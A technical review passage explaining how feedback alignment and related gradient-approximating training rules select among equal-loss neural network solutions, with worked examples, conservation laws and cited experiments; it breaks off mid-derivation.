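# Degeneracy breaking: how gradient-based training selects one of many low-loss solutions

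## Background: many solutions with equal loss, and rules that approximate the gradient

Degeneracy breaking occurs when a neural network's training rule selects particular solutions among many that fit the training data equally well. A large network usually has far more parameters than its training data can determine, so many different parameter settings give the same loss, and the one that training reaches depends partly on the training rule. Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *Align, then memorise* while studying feedback alignment, a rule that replaces part of the usual gradient calculation with fixed random numbers. They found that networks trained this way converge to the solution where the approximate gradient agrees best with the true one.

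### Loss, gradient and backpropagation

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its weights. Take a very small one. A single input number $x$ feeds two hidden units. Hidden unit $k$ multiplies $x$ by a weight $w_k$ and passes the result through a fixed curve $g$, the activation function. The output multiplies each hidden unit's value by a further weight $v_k$ and adds the two:

$$\hat{y} = v_1\, g(w_1 x) + v_2\, g(w_2 x).$$

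Common choices for $g$ are tanh and erf, very similar S-shaped curves running from −1 to 1, and ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

The loss $J$ measures how far the outputs are from the targets. For one training example with output $\hat{y}$, target $y$ and error $e = \hat{y} - y$, a common choice is $J = \tfrac{1}{2}e^2$, which is then averaged over all the examples. A low-loss solution is a setting of the weights that puts the training loss at or near its minimum. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient entry, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The learning rate $\eta$ scales the steps.

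For the small network, the chain rule of calculus gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial v_k} = e\, g(w_k x), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial w_k} = e\, v_k\, g'(w_k x)\, x.$$

The output weight $v_k$ appears in the formula for $w_k$ because changing $w_k$ affects the output only through $v_k$. The error must therefore travel backward through the same weight that carried the signal forward. If $v_k$ is negative, for example, raising the hidden unit's value lowers the output, so the correction to $w_k$ must also reverse sign.

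Backpropagation performs this calculation in networks with many layers. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (Scardecchia, 2025) describes it as two passes. The forward pass computes the output and stores the activity of every unit. The backward pass carries the error from the output toward the input, multiplying it at each layer by the transpose of the forward weight matrix (the same numbers with rows and columns exchanged) and by the local slopes $g'$.

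### Why so many solutions have the same loss

Suppose $g$ is tanh, and the weights $w = (1, 3)$, $v = (2, -1)$ fit the training data perfectly. The network then computes $2\tanh(x) - \tanh(3x)$. Swapping the two hidden units along with their weights gives $w = (3, 1)$, $v = (-1, 2)$, which produces the same sum in another order. Because tanh is odd ($\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$), reversing the signs of both weights of either unit also leaves the output unchanged. The two orders and four choices of sign give eight settings of the weights that compute the same function. With $h$ hidden units there are $h! \cdot 2^h$ such settings, or about $10^{188}$ for a hundred units. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) collects the known symmetries of this kind and cites older theorems showing that, under stated conditions, swaps and sign flips account for all the redundancy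 in tanh networks.

ReLU has no sign-flip symmetry because it outputs zero for negative inputs, but it does allow scale to move between layers: $\max(0, \alpha z) = \alpha \max(0, z)$ for any positive $\alpha$. A hidden unit with $w_1 = 1$, $v_1 = 2$ therefore contributes the same as one with $w_1 = 2$, $v_1 = 1$ or $w_1 = 10$, $v_1 = 0.2$. These settings lie on a continuous curve, whereas the tanh network had separate copies. ReLU networks can also contain redundancies that exchange and rescaling do not capture, and Zhao and colleagues report that the list of symmetries for these networks is complete only under extra conditions. Transformers, the architecture of current language models, also have continuous symmetries. Their attention layers compare inputs through the product of two weight matrices, so applying an invertible matrix to one and undoing it in the other leaves the comparison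 unchanged.

All of these transformations preserve the network's output on every input. A second, looser kind of freedom comes from having fewer constraints than weights. Each training example imposes one equation on the weights, that the output for $x_i$ equal $y_i$, and each equation typically removes one dimension from the set of solutions. With $n$ weights and $d$ examples, $n - d$ dimensions remain. The small network has four weights, so a single training example leaves a three-dimensional surface of perfect fits. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves that for smooth activation functions, and possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data, the zero-loss set is a smooth surface of dimension $n - d$. At a typical point on it, the loss curves upward in $d$ directions and is flat, to second order, in the other $n - d$. The general theorem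 allows this surface to be empty, but Cooper rules that out for feedforward networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples and whose activation function resembles a smoothed ReLU.

Symmetric copies make identical predictions, so it makes no practical difference to a user which one training reaches. But two points on Cooper's surface only have to agree on the training examples, and they may disagree on other inputs as much as the architecture allows.

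In a teacher-student setup, one network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) proves that a shallow ReLU student in which only the hidden units' incoming weights vary has $n!$ isolated perfect solutions when it and the teacher both have $n$ hidden units. A student with even one more unit has infinitely many. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) shows that one extra unit per layer is enough to join the separate symmetric minima into a single connected zero-loss set. For networks of practical size, Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe wide, connected valleys. The straight line between two independently trained networks often crosses a region of high loss, but researchers can usually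 find a curved path between them along which the loss stays low.

Huang and Deng also explain the term "degeneracy" by comparing the loss to a physical system's energy and the global minima to its states of lowest energy. Physicists call states degenerate when they share the same energy, and a neural network is likewise degenerate when many different weight settings give the same loss. In singular learning theory, a Bayesian account of models with redundant parameters, the word refers to flat directions around a single solution, as in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026).

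### Implicit bias

When two solutions have equal loss, something else determines which one training selects. One option is to change the loss, for instance by adding a penalty on large weights, which makes some formerly equal solutions worse than others. A preference can also come from the training procedure alone, through the starting weights, the step size, the order of the examples, or the update formula. This second kind of preference, which is not written into the loss, is called implicit bias or implicit regularisation. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, accordingly treats it as a question of which preference the algorithm imposes in selecting a solution.

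Ordinary gradient descent also has implicit biases, which researchers study widely because they might explain why networks with many more weights than training examples still predict well on new data. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports a widespread belief that implicit bias is a main ingredient in that success. This remains a belief because a training method can favor some solutions without favoring those that predict well on new data. Feedback alignment is useful to study here because its supposed bias depends on numbers that the experimenter draws before training and can inspect afterwards.

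### Why anyone would approximate the gradient

The original motive came from neuroscience. In the small network, the update to $w_k$ needs the value of $v_k$, which a computer can look up. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, passes signals one way, and a neuron has no known way to read the strengths of the synapses downstream of it. Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem in 1987, and Francis Crick raised the same objection two years later. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) review the proposed solutions in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*. Chemical transport back along the nerve fibre is orders of magnitude slower than neural signalling. A separate return network would work only if something kept its connections matched to the forward ones. Two-way connections are common in the cortex, but Scardecchia notes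 that they do not match precisely in strength or even in sign.

There is also an engineering motive for approximating the gradient. Backpropagation sends the error backward one layer at a time, so the early layers can't be updated until the later ones have been processed. Refinetti and colleagues point out that this prevents efficient parallel training, which becomes a bigger problem as networks grow. A rule that sent the error to all layers at once would let them be updated at the same time.

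Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks*, proposed a startlingly simple way around weight transport. They drew a random matrix before training, kept it fixed, and used it wherever backpropagation would use the transposed forward weights. In the small network this means replacing $v_k$ by a random number $b_k$ in the update for $w_k$, while $v_k$ itself still follows its true gradient:

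$$\Delta v_k = -\eta\, e\, g(w_k x), \qquad \Delta w_k = -\eta\, e\, b_k\, g'(w_k x)\, x.$$

This is feedback alignment (FA), and the fixed numbers are the feedback weights. *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Nøkland, 2016) introduced direct feedback alignment (DFA), which sends the output error directly to each hidden layer through a separate random matrix.

For a deep network, write $W_l$ for the weights into layer $l$, $h_{l-1}$ for the activities that enter it, and $a_l = W_l h_{l-1}$ for its summed input before the activation function. Let $L$ be the last layer, $F_l$ a fixed random matrix of suitable size, and $\odot$ multiplication entry by entry. Under all three rules the weights change by $-\eta\,\delta a_l\, h_{l-1}^{\top}$, and at the output $\delta a_L = e$. The rules differ only in the error signal $\delta a_l$ that reaches a hidden layer:

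| Rule | Error signal at hidden layer $l$ | Return path of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | $\delta a_l = (W_{l+1}^{\top}\,\delta a_{l+1}) \odot g'(a_l)$ | layer by layer, through the transposed forward weights |
| FA | $\delta a_l = (F_l\,\delta a_{l+1}) \odot g'(a_l)$ | layer by layer, through fixed random matrices |
| DFA | $\delta a_l = (F_l\, e) \odot g'(a_l)$ | from the output directly to each layer, through fixed random matrices |

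With a single hidden layer, as in the small network, FA and DFA are the same rule. The hidden-layer signal in both is not the gradient of the loss. *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment* (2026) states this explicitly but follows the custom of calling the signal a gradient. "Approximate gradient" is a safer name for an update direction used in place of the true gradient. Other methods start from random feedback weights but also train them, which brings performance closer to that of backpropagation. Here, FA and DFA refer only to the versions with fixed feedback weights.

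It is surprising that such a rule learns at all, and the early experiments mainly showed that it does. Lillicrap and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. Averaged over 20 runs, its error on test images was 2.1% with FA and 2.4% with backpropagation. The benchmark is too easy for this gap to show that FA is better, but the comparison was not designed to favour FA, since they tuned the learning rate and the scale of the starting weights for backpropagation and reused both for FA. Nøkland found that fully connected networks trained with DFA were almost as accurate as those trained with backpropagation on digits and on small colour photographs.

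One of Nøkland's smaller experiments bears more directly on the choice between solutions. He froze the first layer of a digit network at random weights and trained the layers above it by backpropagation until the training error was about 5%. Then he unfroze the first layer. When backpropagation trained it, the error fell to zero in about 50 epochs (passes through the training data). When DFA trained it from the same point, the error first rose and then fell to zero in about the same time, so DFA evidently took a different path to a perfect fit.

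These rules remain incomplete as models of the brain. They remove the need to copy weights but leave other objections to backpropagation unanswered, such as its separate phases for computing an output and learning from it. *Does Feedback Alignment Work at Biological Timescales?* (Bacvanski, Ziyin and Poggio, 2025) modelled activity and learning in continuous time and found that FA-type learning fails when the input signal and the error signal no longer overlap at the synapse.

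### Alignment, and the claim of 2021

Lillicrap and colleagues showed that random feedback helps when the update lies, on average, within 90° of the one from backpropagation, because a small enough step in any such direction lowers the loss. In their experiments, the angle started close to 90°, as expected for a random direction in a space of many dimensions, and soon shrank, though never to zero. Since the feedback weights were fixed, the forward weights must have moved into closer alignment with them, which is why the method is called feedback alignment.

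Two cosines measure the effect. The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers $A$ and $B$ is

$$\cos(A, B) = \frac{A \cdot B}{\lVert A\rVert\, \lVert B\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Weight alignment is the cosine between the forward weights and the corresponding feedback weights. With one hidden layer that is simply $\cos(v, b)$. In deeper networks under DFA the shapes of the matrices no longer match, so Refinetti and colleagues compare $W_l$ with the product $F_l F_{l-1}^{\top}$ for the intermediate layers, and the last layer's weights with $F_{L-1}^{\top}$. Gradient alignment is the cosine between the approximate gradient and the true one. They compute it from the error signals $\delta a_l$ of the hidden layers, leaving out the output layer, whose signal is exact under every rule. The two measures tend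 to rise together but are not interchangeable. Even in the small network, the slopes $g'$ enter gradient alignment and play no part in weight alignment.

Now return to the eight tanh solutions, and suppose the random draw gave $b = (3, 1)$. All eight have the same loss, but their weight alignments differ:

| Output weights $v$ | Weight alignment $\cos(v, b)$ |
|---|---|
| $(2, 1)$ | 0.99 |
| $(1, 2)$ and $(2, -1)$ | 0.71 |
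| $(1, -2)$ | 0.14 |
| $(-1, 2)$ | −0.14 |
| $(-2, 1)$ and $(-1, -2)$ | −0.71 |
| $(-2, -1)$ | −0.99 |

FA's updates nearly match those of backpropagation near the solution in the first row, but near the solution in the last row FA would move the hidden weights in almost the direction that increases the loss fastest.

Refinetti and colleagues claimed in 2021 that this difference determines which solution training reaches. A network trained by backpropagation may end at any of the equivalent solutions, depending on its initial weights. According to them, a network trained by DFA first aligns with its feedback weights, then fits the data, and converges to the solution with the highest gradient alignment among those of equal loss. Here that would be $v = (2, 1)$ with $w = (1, -3)$, whatever the initial weights. They named the effect degeneracy breaking. The analogy with physics is a little loose,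 because a perturbation breaks a degeneracy in a physical system by making the energies unequal, whereas under DFA the losses stay equal and only the chance of reaching each solution changes.

Refinetti and colleagues supported the claim for two-layer networks with the erf activation by deriving equations that track training under DFA, in the limit of very many input dimensions and with a fresh example at every step. They had no such equations for deep networks trained on images, so they relied on comparing the weights that separate training runs reached.

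## Why fixed feedback weights single out a solution: a worked example and a conserved quantity

### Mirror solutions under the two rules

Reversing the signs of both weights of a hidden unit turns each of the eight tanh solutions into another. Changing only $(w_1, v_1)$ to $(-w_1, -v_1)$ leaves the output and the error $e$ the same on every input. The gradient entry for $v_1$, which is $e\,g(w_1x)$, changes sign because tanh is odd. The entry for $w_1$, which is $e\,v_1\,g'(w_1x)\,x$, changes sign because $v_1$ does, while the slope $g'$ is the same at $w_1x$ and $-w_1x$. The gradient therefore changes in the same way as the weights. If the starting weights of two gradient descent runs differ only by this reversal, their weights differ only by it at every step, and so do the solutions they reach. The same holds for swapping the two hidden units.

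So gradient descent has no built-in bias between mirror solutions, and the starting point alone determines which one it reaches. Under the usual random initialisation, a starting point and its mirror image are equally probable. Among many runs that reach one of the eight solutions, about an eighth should therefore reach each one.

FA breaks this symmetry because its update for $w_1$ uses the fixed number $b_1$ where the gradient has $v_1$. Reversing the unit's signs leaves this update unchanged, but it would have to change sign for the two runs to stay mirror images. The symmetry returns only if $b_1$ changes sign as well, so a network with feedback weights $(-3, 1)$ is the mirror image of one with $(3, 1)$. A random draw gives either pair with equal probability, so the mirror solutions are equally common on average over draws of the feedback weights, though not necessarily for any single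 draw.

This argument shows that FA can favour one mirror solution over another. A case small enough to solve by hand helps us find out which one it favours, and how reliably.

### A network with two weights

Let the network have one hidden unit and no activation function, so that its output is $w_2 w_1 x$, and let the target be $x$ itself. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the average loss is

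$$J = \tfrac12 (w_1 w_2 - 1)^2.$$

The solutions are the points with $w_1 w_2 = 1$, which form a hyperbola with one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative. Flipping both signs maps one branch onto the other. Moving along a branch multiplies one weight by a factor and divides the other by the same factor, as when rescaling layers in a ReLU network. The example therefore contains both symmetries that produce equal-loss solutions in larger networks.

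Write $r = 1 - w_1 w_2$ for the amount by which the product still falls short. With infinitely small steps, the two rules become

$$\text{gradient flow:}\quad \dot w_1 = w_2\, r, \quad \dot w_2 = w_1\, r; \qquad\qquad \text{FA:}\quad \dot w_1 = b\, r, \quad \dot w_2 = w_1\, r,$$

where a dot marks the rate of change in time. Lillicrap and colleagues drew the paths of this system for $b = 1$ to explain why their method works, and *Learning in the Machine* (2016) solves it exactly for any starting point.

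Each rule keeps one combination of the weights constant. Under gradient flow, $w_1 \dot w_1$ and $w_2 \dot w_2$ both equal $w_1 w_2 r$, so

$$w_1^2 - w_2^2 = \text{constant}.$$

Under FA, $b\,\dot w_2$ and $w_1 \dot w_1$ both equal $b\,w_1 r$, so

$$b\,w_2 - \tfrac12 w_1^2 = \text{constant}.$$

We can see the symmetry argument in these two formulas. Reversing the signs of both $w_1$ and $w_2$ leaves $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ unchanged but changes $b\,w_2 - \tfrac12 w_1^2$, because $w_2$ is not squared there.

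The FA formula describes a parabola in the plane of the two weights, and training moves along it until it meets the hyperbola of solutions. If both weights start at zero, the constant is zero, so $w_2 = w_1^2/(2b)$, and substituting this into $w_1 w_2 = 1$ gives $w_1^3 = 2b$. The weights end at about $(1.26, 0.79)$ for $b = 1$ and about $(-1.26, -0.79)$ for $b = -1$, so changing only the sign of $b$ moves the endpoint to the other branch of the hyperbola. Gradient flow that starts at zero stays there, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. Chu and Bacho (2023) point out in *Random Feedback Alignment Algorithms to train Neural Networks* that all-zero weights are also a resting point of backpropagation in deeper networks, but not of FA.

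The output weight $w_2$ takes the sign of $b$ because the hidden weight $w_1$ moves first. At zero weights $w_2$ cannot move, but $w_1$ moves in the direction of $b$. Once $w_1$ has the sign of $b$, $\dot w_2 = w_1 r$ pushes $w_2$ in the same direction. Reversing the sign of the target changes the sign of $w_1$ but not that of $w_2$. If the target were $-x$, $r$ would start at $-1$ and $w_1$ would move against $b$. Both factors in $w_1 r$ would then have reversed signs, so $w_2$ would still move in the direction of $b$.

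### A start against the feedback

We learn little from starting at zero about a network whose weights initially disagree with the feedback. If training instead starts at $(w_1, w_2) = (0.05, -0.10)$ with $b = 1$, then $w_2$ and $b$ have opposite signs, so the update to $w_1$ initially points opposite to the direction that lowers the loss.

Gradient flow from this point ends near $(-1.00, -1.00)$. Adding its two equations gives $\dot w_1 + \dot w_2 = r\,(w_1 + w_2)$, so the sum of the weights can never change sign. It starts at $-0.05$, which commits the run to the negative branch. FA from the same point ends near $(1.31, 0.76)$, on the positive branch, after passing through these stages:

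| Stage of the FA run | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Loss | $b\,w_2 + w_1^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.505 | −0.10 |
| Loss at its highest | 0.26 | −0.07 | 0.518 | 0 |
| Output weight changes sign | 0.45 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.20 |
| Solution | 1.31 | 0.76 | 0 | 2.49 |

The loss rises before it falls. Its rate of change under FA is

$$\dot J = -(b\,w_2 + w_1^2)\, r^2,$$

so it rises whenever $b\,w_2 + w_1^2$ is negative. The two terms have separate origins. The term $b\,w_2$ comes from the hidden weight, where FA uses the wrong signal, and $w_1^2$ comes from the output weight, which follows its true gradient under either rule. In this run the loss turns downward while $w_2$ is still negative, because $w_1$ has grown enough for the output weight's progress to outweigh the damage done at the hidden weight. Nøkland's digit network showed a similar rise after its switch to DFA, but it is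 far too large for this formula to explain that rise.

### What alignment decides and what the start decides

With a single hidden unit, weight alignment and the hidden layer's gradient alignment are both 1 if $w_2$ and $b$ have the same sign and −1 if their signs differ. With $b = 1$, every point on the positive branch is therefore perfectly aligned, so maximizing alignment alone would not favor $(1.26, 0.79)$ over $(1, 1)$ or $(10, 0.1)$. Alignment determines the branch, and the conserved quantity and starting weights determine where on it training ends. The endpoint also depends on the size of the feedback weight. From zero weights with $b = 4$, the run ends at $(2, 0.5)$, with the same alignment as before.

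This separation also holds in wider networks. *Learning in the Machine* also treats a linear network with one input, one output and any number of hidden units. The hidden weight of unit $k$ changes at rate $b_k r$, with the same $r$ for every unit, so the changes in the hidden weights stay proportional to the feedback weights. From zero weights with $b = (3, 1)$, the hidden weights end at about $(1.75, 0.58)$ and the output weights at about $(0.51, 0.17)$. Both are parallel to $b$, and the weight alignment reaches its maximum of 1. But a two-dimensional family of other solutions also has output weights parallel to $b$, since the hidden weights can then change in any way that keeps the output right. The claim of Refinetti and colleagues fits the tanh example well, where only one of eight isolated solutions is best aligned, but it doesn't fully determine which solution training selects when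 solutions form continuous families.

The starting weights also determine which branch FA reaches. Near a solution, the remaining error shrinks under FA if $b\,w_2 + w_1^2$ is positive and grows if it is negative. For $b = 1$, this expression is positive on the whole positive branch and on the part of the negative branch where $w_1 < -1$. FA can therefore settle at a solution where the hidden weight's update has the opposite sign to the gradient-descent update. For example, a run that starts at $(-2, -0.4)$ ends near $(-1.94, -0.52)$. Lillicrap and colleagues marked the region of such starts in their diagram and noted that starting near zero avoids it.

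The exact solution shows how near is near enough. Call the conserved quantity $C$, so that for $b = 1$ the path is $w_2 = \tfrac12 w_1^2 + C$. It meets the solutions where

$$w_1^3 + 2C\,w_1 - 2 = 0.$$

If $C$ is greater than −1.5, this cubic equation has a single real root, which is positive, so the run must end on the aligned branch. Any start with both weights between −1 and 1 satisfies this condition. The branch FA reaches is therefore quite robust to the initial weights in this example, far more so than under gradient flow, where two nearly identical starts can end on opposite branches. But even here, FA does not reach the aligned branch from all initial weights.

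Chu and Bacho tested the same idea about stability on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They trained one copy by backpropagation and one by FA, from the same initial weights and on the same sequence of images. After 25,000 updates they copied the FA weights into the network trained by backpropagation, and the weights of the two networks stayed close from then on. In a separate run they copied the backpropagation weights into the FA network, which then moved quickly away from that solution, and its accuracy dropped at once.

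The two-weight network shows the same asymmetry. Near a solution, gradient flow shrinks the error at a rate proportional to $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. This is always positive, so every solution is stable under gradient flow, including those that FA finds. Under FA with $b = 1$, the solution $(-0.5, -2)$ is unstable because the corresponding factor, $b\,w_2 + w_1^2$, is $-1.75$. A slight disturbance there grows, and depending on its direction, the weights end near either $(2.27, 0.44)$, which is aligned with the feedback, or $(-1.77, -0.57)$, which is not.

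Chu and Bacho conclude from a first-order calculation that positive gradient alignment is the condition for a solution to be stable under FA. The two-weight example agrees when alignment is measured over all the weights together, since $b\,w_2 + w_1^2$ is positive exactly when the complete FA update has a positive component along the direction that lowers the loss. The condition would be too strict if applied to each layer separately, because the solution near $(-1.94, -0.52)$ is stable although its hidden layer is misaligned. Requiring stability therefore rules out some badly aligned solutions, but doesn't by itself select the best-aligned one.

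### An update that is the gradient of no loss

If FA prefers some solutions of equal loss to others, perhaps it is gradient descent on a different loss, one with an extra term that rewards alignment. The two-weight example rules this out. For any smooth function, differentiating first by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$ gives the same result as differentiating in the other order. If the FA update were the downhill gradient of some function, the rate of $w_1$ differentiated by $w_2$ would have to equal the rate of $w_2$ differentiated by $w_1$. Instead,

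$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_2}\big[b(1 - w_1 w_2)\big] = -b\,w_1, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial w_1}\big[w_1(1 - w_1 w_2)\big] = 1 - 2 w_1 w_2.$$

At zero weights the left side is 0 and the right side is 1, so the FA update is not the gradient of any loss function, including $J$ with added terms. For gradient flow, both sides equal $1 - 2w_1w_2$, as a gradient requires. The preference is therefore an implicit bias in a strong sense, because nobody could write it into the loss and get the same training run by ordinary gradient descent.

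There is a looser sense in which FA often does follow the loss. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, prove that wherever an update lowers a loss, one can write it as the negative gradient multiplied by a positive definite matrix, which is a matrix that never turns a direction by 90° or more. This amounts to steepest descent with a changed measure of distance between weight settings. In the two-weight network such a matrix is easy to find as long as $b$ and $w_2$ have the same sign:

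$$\begin{pmatrix} \dot w_1 \\ \dot w_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} b/w_2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_2\, r \\ w_1\, r \end{pmatrix}.$$

The vector on the right is the negative gradient. When $w_2$ equals $b$, the matrix has no effect and FA coincides with gradient flow. Early in the run from $(0.05, -0.10)$, the loss rises, so no suitable matrix exists. Shoji and colleagues handle temporary rises by averaging the loss over a window of time. Their example is FA on handwritten digits, where the loss sometimes rises from one step to the next but its average falls. Their theorem covers every rule that makes progress, so it cannot explain why one successful rule reaches a different solution from another. The explanation has to come from the matrix, which for FA depends on $b$.

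FA is also not the only rule of this kind. Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025), in *Curl Descent*, studied networks in which some weights follow the gradient and others move in exactly the opposite direction, motivated by the variety of learning rules that experiments find at real synapses. They prove that when both kinds of weight are present, the combined update is not the gradient of any function. Their smallest example is the same two-weight network with the sign of $\dot w_2$ reversed:

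| Rule | $\dot w_1$ | $\dot w_2$ | Conserved quantity | Stable solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | $w_2 r$ | $w_1 r$ | $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ | all |
| FA | $b\,r$ | $w_1 r$ | $b\,w_2 - \tfrac12 w_1^2$ | those with $b\,w_2 + w_1^2 > 0$ |
| Curl descent | $w_2 r$ | $-w_1 r$ | $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | those with $\lvert w_2\rvert > \lvert w_1\rvert$ |

All three rules stop at any exact solution, but they differ in which solutions attract nearby weights. In the run that Ninou and colleagues plot, curl descent also raises the loss at first, then converges faster than gradient flow because the detour takes it away from the flat region around zero. But under curl descent, half of the solutions on each branch no longer attract nearby weights. If the weights start small, they never reach a solution, because they move along a circle around zero that is too small to touch the hyperbola. In larger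 linear networks, Ninou and colleagues found that the whole set of solutions can stay stable if only a modest share of the weights move opposite to gradient descent and the hidden layer is large enough relative to the input. So a rule that departs from the gradient does not necessarily select among solutions by destabilising some of them.

### The conserved quantity in larger networks

Robertson and Koyejo (2024), in *Implicit Regularization in Feedback Alignment Learning Mechanisms for Neural Networks*, extended the FA law from two weights to ReLU networks of any width and depth. It holds separately for every hidden unit. Let $u$ be the list of weights coming into the unit, $v$ the list of weights going out of it, and $f$ the corresponding feedback weights. With infinitely small steps,

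$$f \cdot v - \tfrac12 \lVert u \rVert^2 = \text{constant}.$$

With one input, one hidden unit and one output, this is the formula of the two-weight example.

The proof takes a few lines. Let $h$ be the activities entering the unit for one training example, $a = u \cdot h$ its summed input, and $\delta$ the error signal at the next layer. The outgoing and incoming weights change at the rates

$$\dot v = -g(a)\,\delta, \qquad \dot u = -(f \cdot \delta)\, g'(a)\, h.$$

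Multiplying the outgoing rate by $f$ gives $f \cdot \dot v = -(f \cdot \delta)\, g(a)$, and multiplying the incoming rate by $u$ gives $u \cdot \dot u = -(f \cdot \delta)\, g'(a)\, a$. For ReLU, $g'(a)\,a$ equals $g(a)$, since both are $a$ when the unit is active and zero otherwise. The two products are therefore equal for each example and when averaged over all examples. Since $u \cdot \dot u$ is the rate of change of $\tfrac12\lVert u\rVert^2$, the law follows.

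Replacing $f$ by $v$ in the same calculation gives the corresponding law for gradient flow:

$$\lVert v \rVert^2 - \lVert u \rVert^2 = \text{constant}.$$

Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved this result six years earlier in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*. Summing over the units of a layer, they found that gradient flow preserves the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring weight matrices. If all the weights start small, the layers therefore remain nearly balanced in size as they grow, even though the loss itself would allow one layer of a ReLU network to become enormous while another shrinks towards zero.

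Balancedness restricts only the sizes of $u$ and $v$, so a unit can satisfy it with its outgoing weights pointing in any direction. The FA law instead ties the size of $u$ to how far $v$ extends along $f$. If a unit's weights start at zero, its constant is zero and $f \cdot v = \tfrac12 \lVert u \rVert^2$. The component of $v$ along $f$ is then never negative, and $u$ can grow only if that component grows too. In a network with a single output, each output weight must therefore have the same sign as its feedback weight whenever the unit's incoming weights are nonzero.

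For linear networks, Lillicrap and colleagues had already derived a stronger relation between whole matrices. If $W$ contains the output weights, $A$ the hidden weights and $B$ the feedback weights, then $BW + W^\top B^\top = AA^\top + C$, where $C$ is a constant matrix. The diagonal entries of this equation give the unit-by-unit law multiplied by two. Lillicrap and colleagues also proved that FA reduces the error to zero if $C$ is zero, which zero initial weights guarantee, and if the feedback columns do not duplicate one another. Du and colleagues likewise found a matrix version of balancedness for neighbouring linear layers.

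Real training uses finite steps, so neither law can hold exactly. Du and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network on 1,000 data points. When the layers started at the same small size, their squared sizes after 10,000 steps were 42.90, 43.76 and 43.68. In another run, the first layer's squared size started about 9 above the second's and ended about 10 above it. By then both layers had grown so much that the gap was small relative to their squared sizes.

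Robertson and Koyejo tested the FA law on handwritten digits. They used networks with one hidden layer of 15 to 200 leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. They trained each network for 6,000 passes through 4,000 images, after giving 20% of the images wrong labels. They divided the conserved quantity by its initial value, so it would stay at 1 if the law held exactly. For FA, the average deviation from 1 was 1.5 at width 15, about 0.2 at widths from 45 to 75, and 0.01 at width 200.

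So the quantity was not usefully conserved at width 15, but in the widest networks the law was accurate to about one percent. Gradient descent deviated more from its own law, by 22.3 at width 15 and 0.2 at width 200. The step size and momentum (a carry-over from earlier updates) used in these runs both violate the theorem's assumptions, but the experiment did not vary them separately, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the deviations.

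The law also has limits that smaller steps would not remove. The proof needs $g'(a)\,a = g(a)$, which fails for tanh and erf, the activation functions that have the sign-flip symmetry. Both are nearly linear around zero, so the law holds approximately while the weights are small, but it may fail later in training. In deep networks trained with DFA, the two rates in the proof match only for the last hidden layer. In earlier layers, the feedback signal to a hidden unit bypasses the next layer, while the unit's outgoing weights are updated using the error signal at that layer.

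A positive $f \cdot v$ also does not mean that the alignment is high, because $v$ may also grow in directions unrelated to $f$. Robertson and Koyejo derive a lower bound on the cosine for networks with one output. They set every output weight and every feedback weight to 1 at the start and keep each unit's incoming weight vector shorter than $\sqrt2$. The output weights then stay positive throughout training, and their cosine with the feedback weights is at least $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of hidden units. For 100 units the bound is 0.1. The cosine in such a network starts at 1, so the bound limits how much alignment the network can lose during training.

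Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that their theory only bounds alignment and does not directly explain why it can increase. In their digit experiments, FA networks that started from ordinary random weights became steadily more aligned with their feedback weights. The conservation law allows this growth, but it would also hold if neither $\lVert u \rVert$ nor $f \cdot v$ changed. Explaining the growth requires tracking the weights over time, as in the two-weight example, where $w_1$ moved towards $b$ and caused $w_2$ to follow.

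## Two-layer networks: the weights align first and fit the data second

Refinetti and colleagues tracked how alignment grows in two-layer networks with a very large number of inputs. In that limit, a few averages describe thousands of weights, and the equations for those averages show when the output weights turn towards the feedback weights and how the loss changes in the meantime.

### A teacher, a student and their overlaps

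A student network with $K$ hidden units learns to reproduce a teacher with $M$ hidden units. Both have the form of the small network from the introduction, except that the input $x$ is now a list of $N$ numbers, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each hidden unit therefore has a list of $N$ incoming weights. With a tilde for the teacher's weights, the two outputs are

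$$\hat y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k\, g(\lambda_k), \quad \lambda_k = \frac{w_k \cdot x}{\sqrt N}, \qquad\qquad y = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \tilde v_m\, g(\nu_m), \quad \nu_m = \frac{\tilde w_m \cdot x}{\sqrt N}.$$

The activation function is $g(z) = \mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt2)$, which is odd, like tanh. At each step the student receives a fresh example, computes the error $e = \hat y - y$, and changes its weights by

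$$\Delta w_k = -\frac{\eta}{\sqrt N}\, e\, b_k\, g'(\lambda_k)\, x, \qquad \Delta v_k = -\frac{\eta}{N}\, e\, g(\lambda_k).$$

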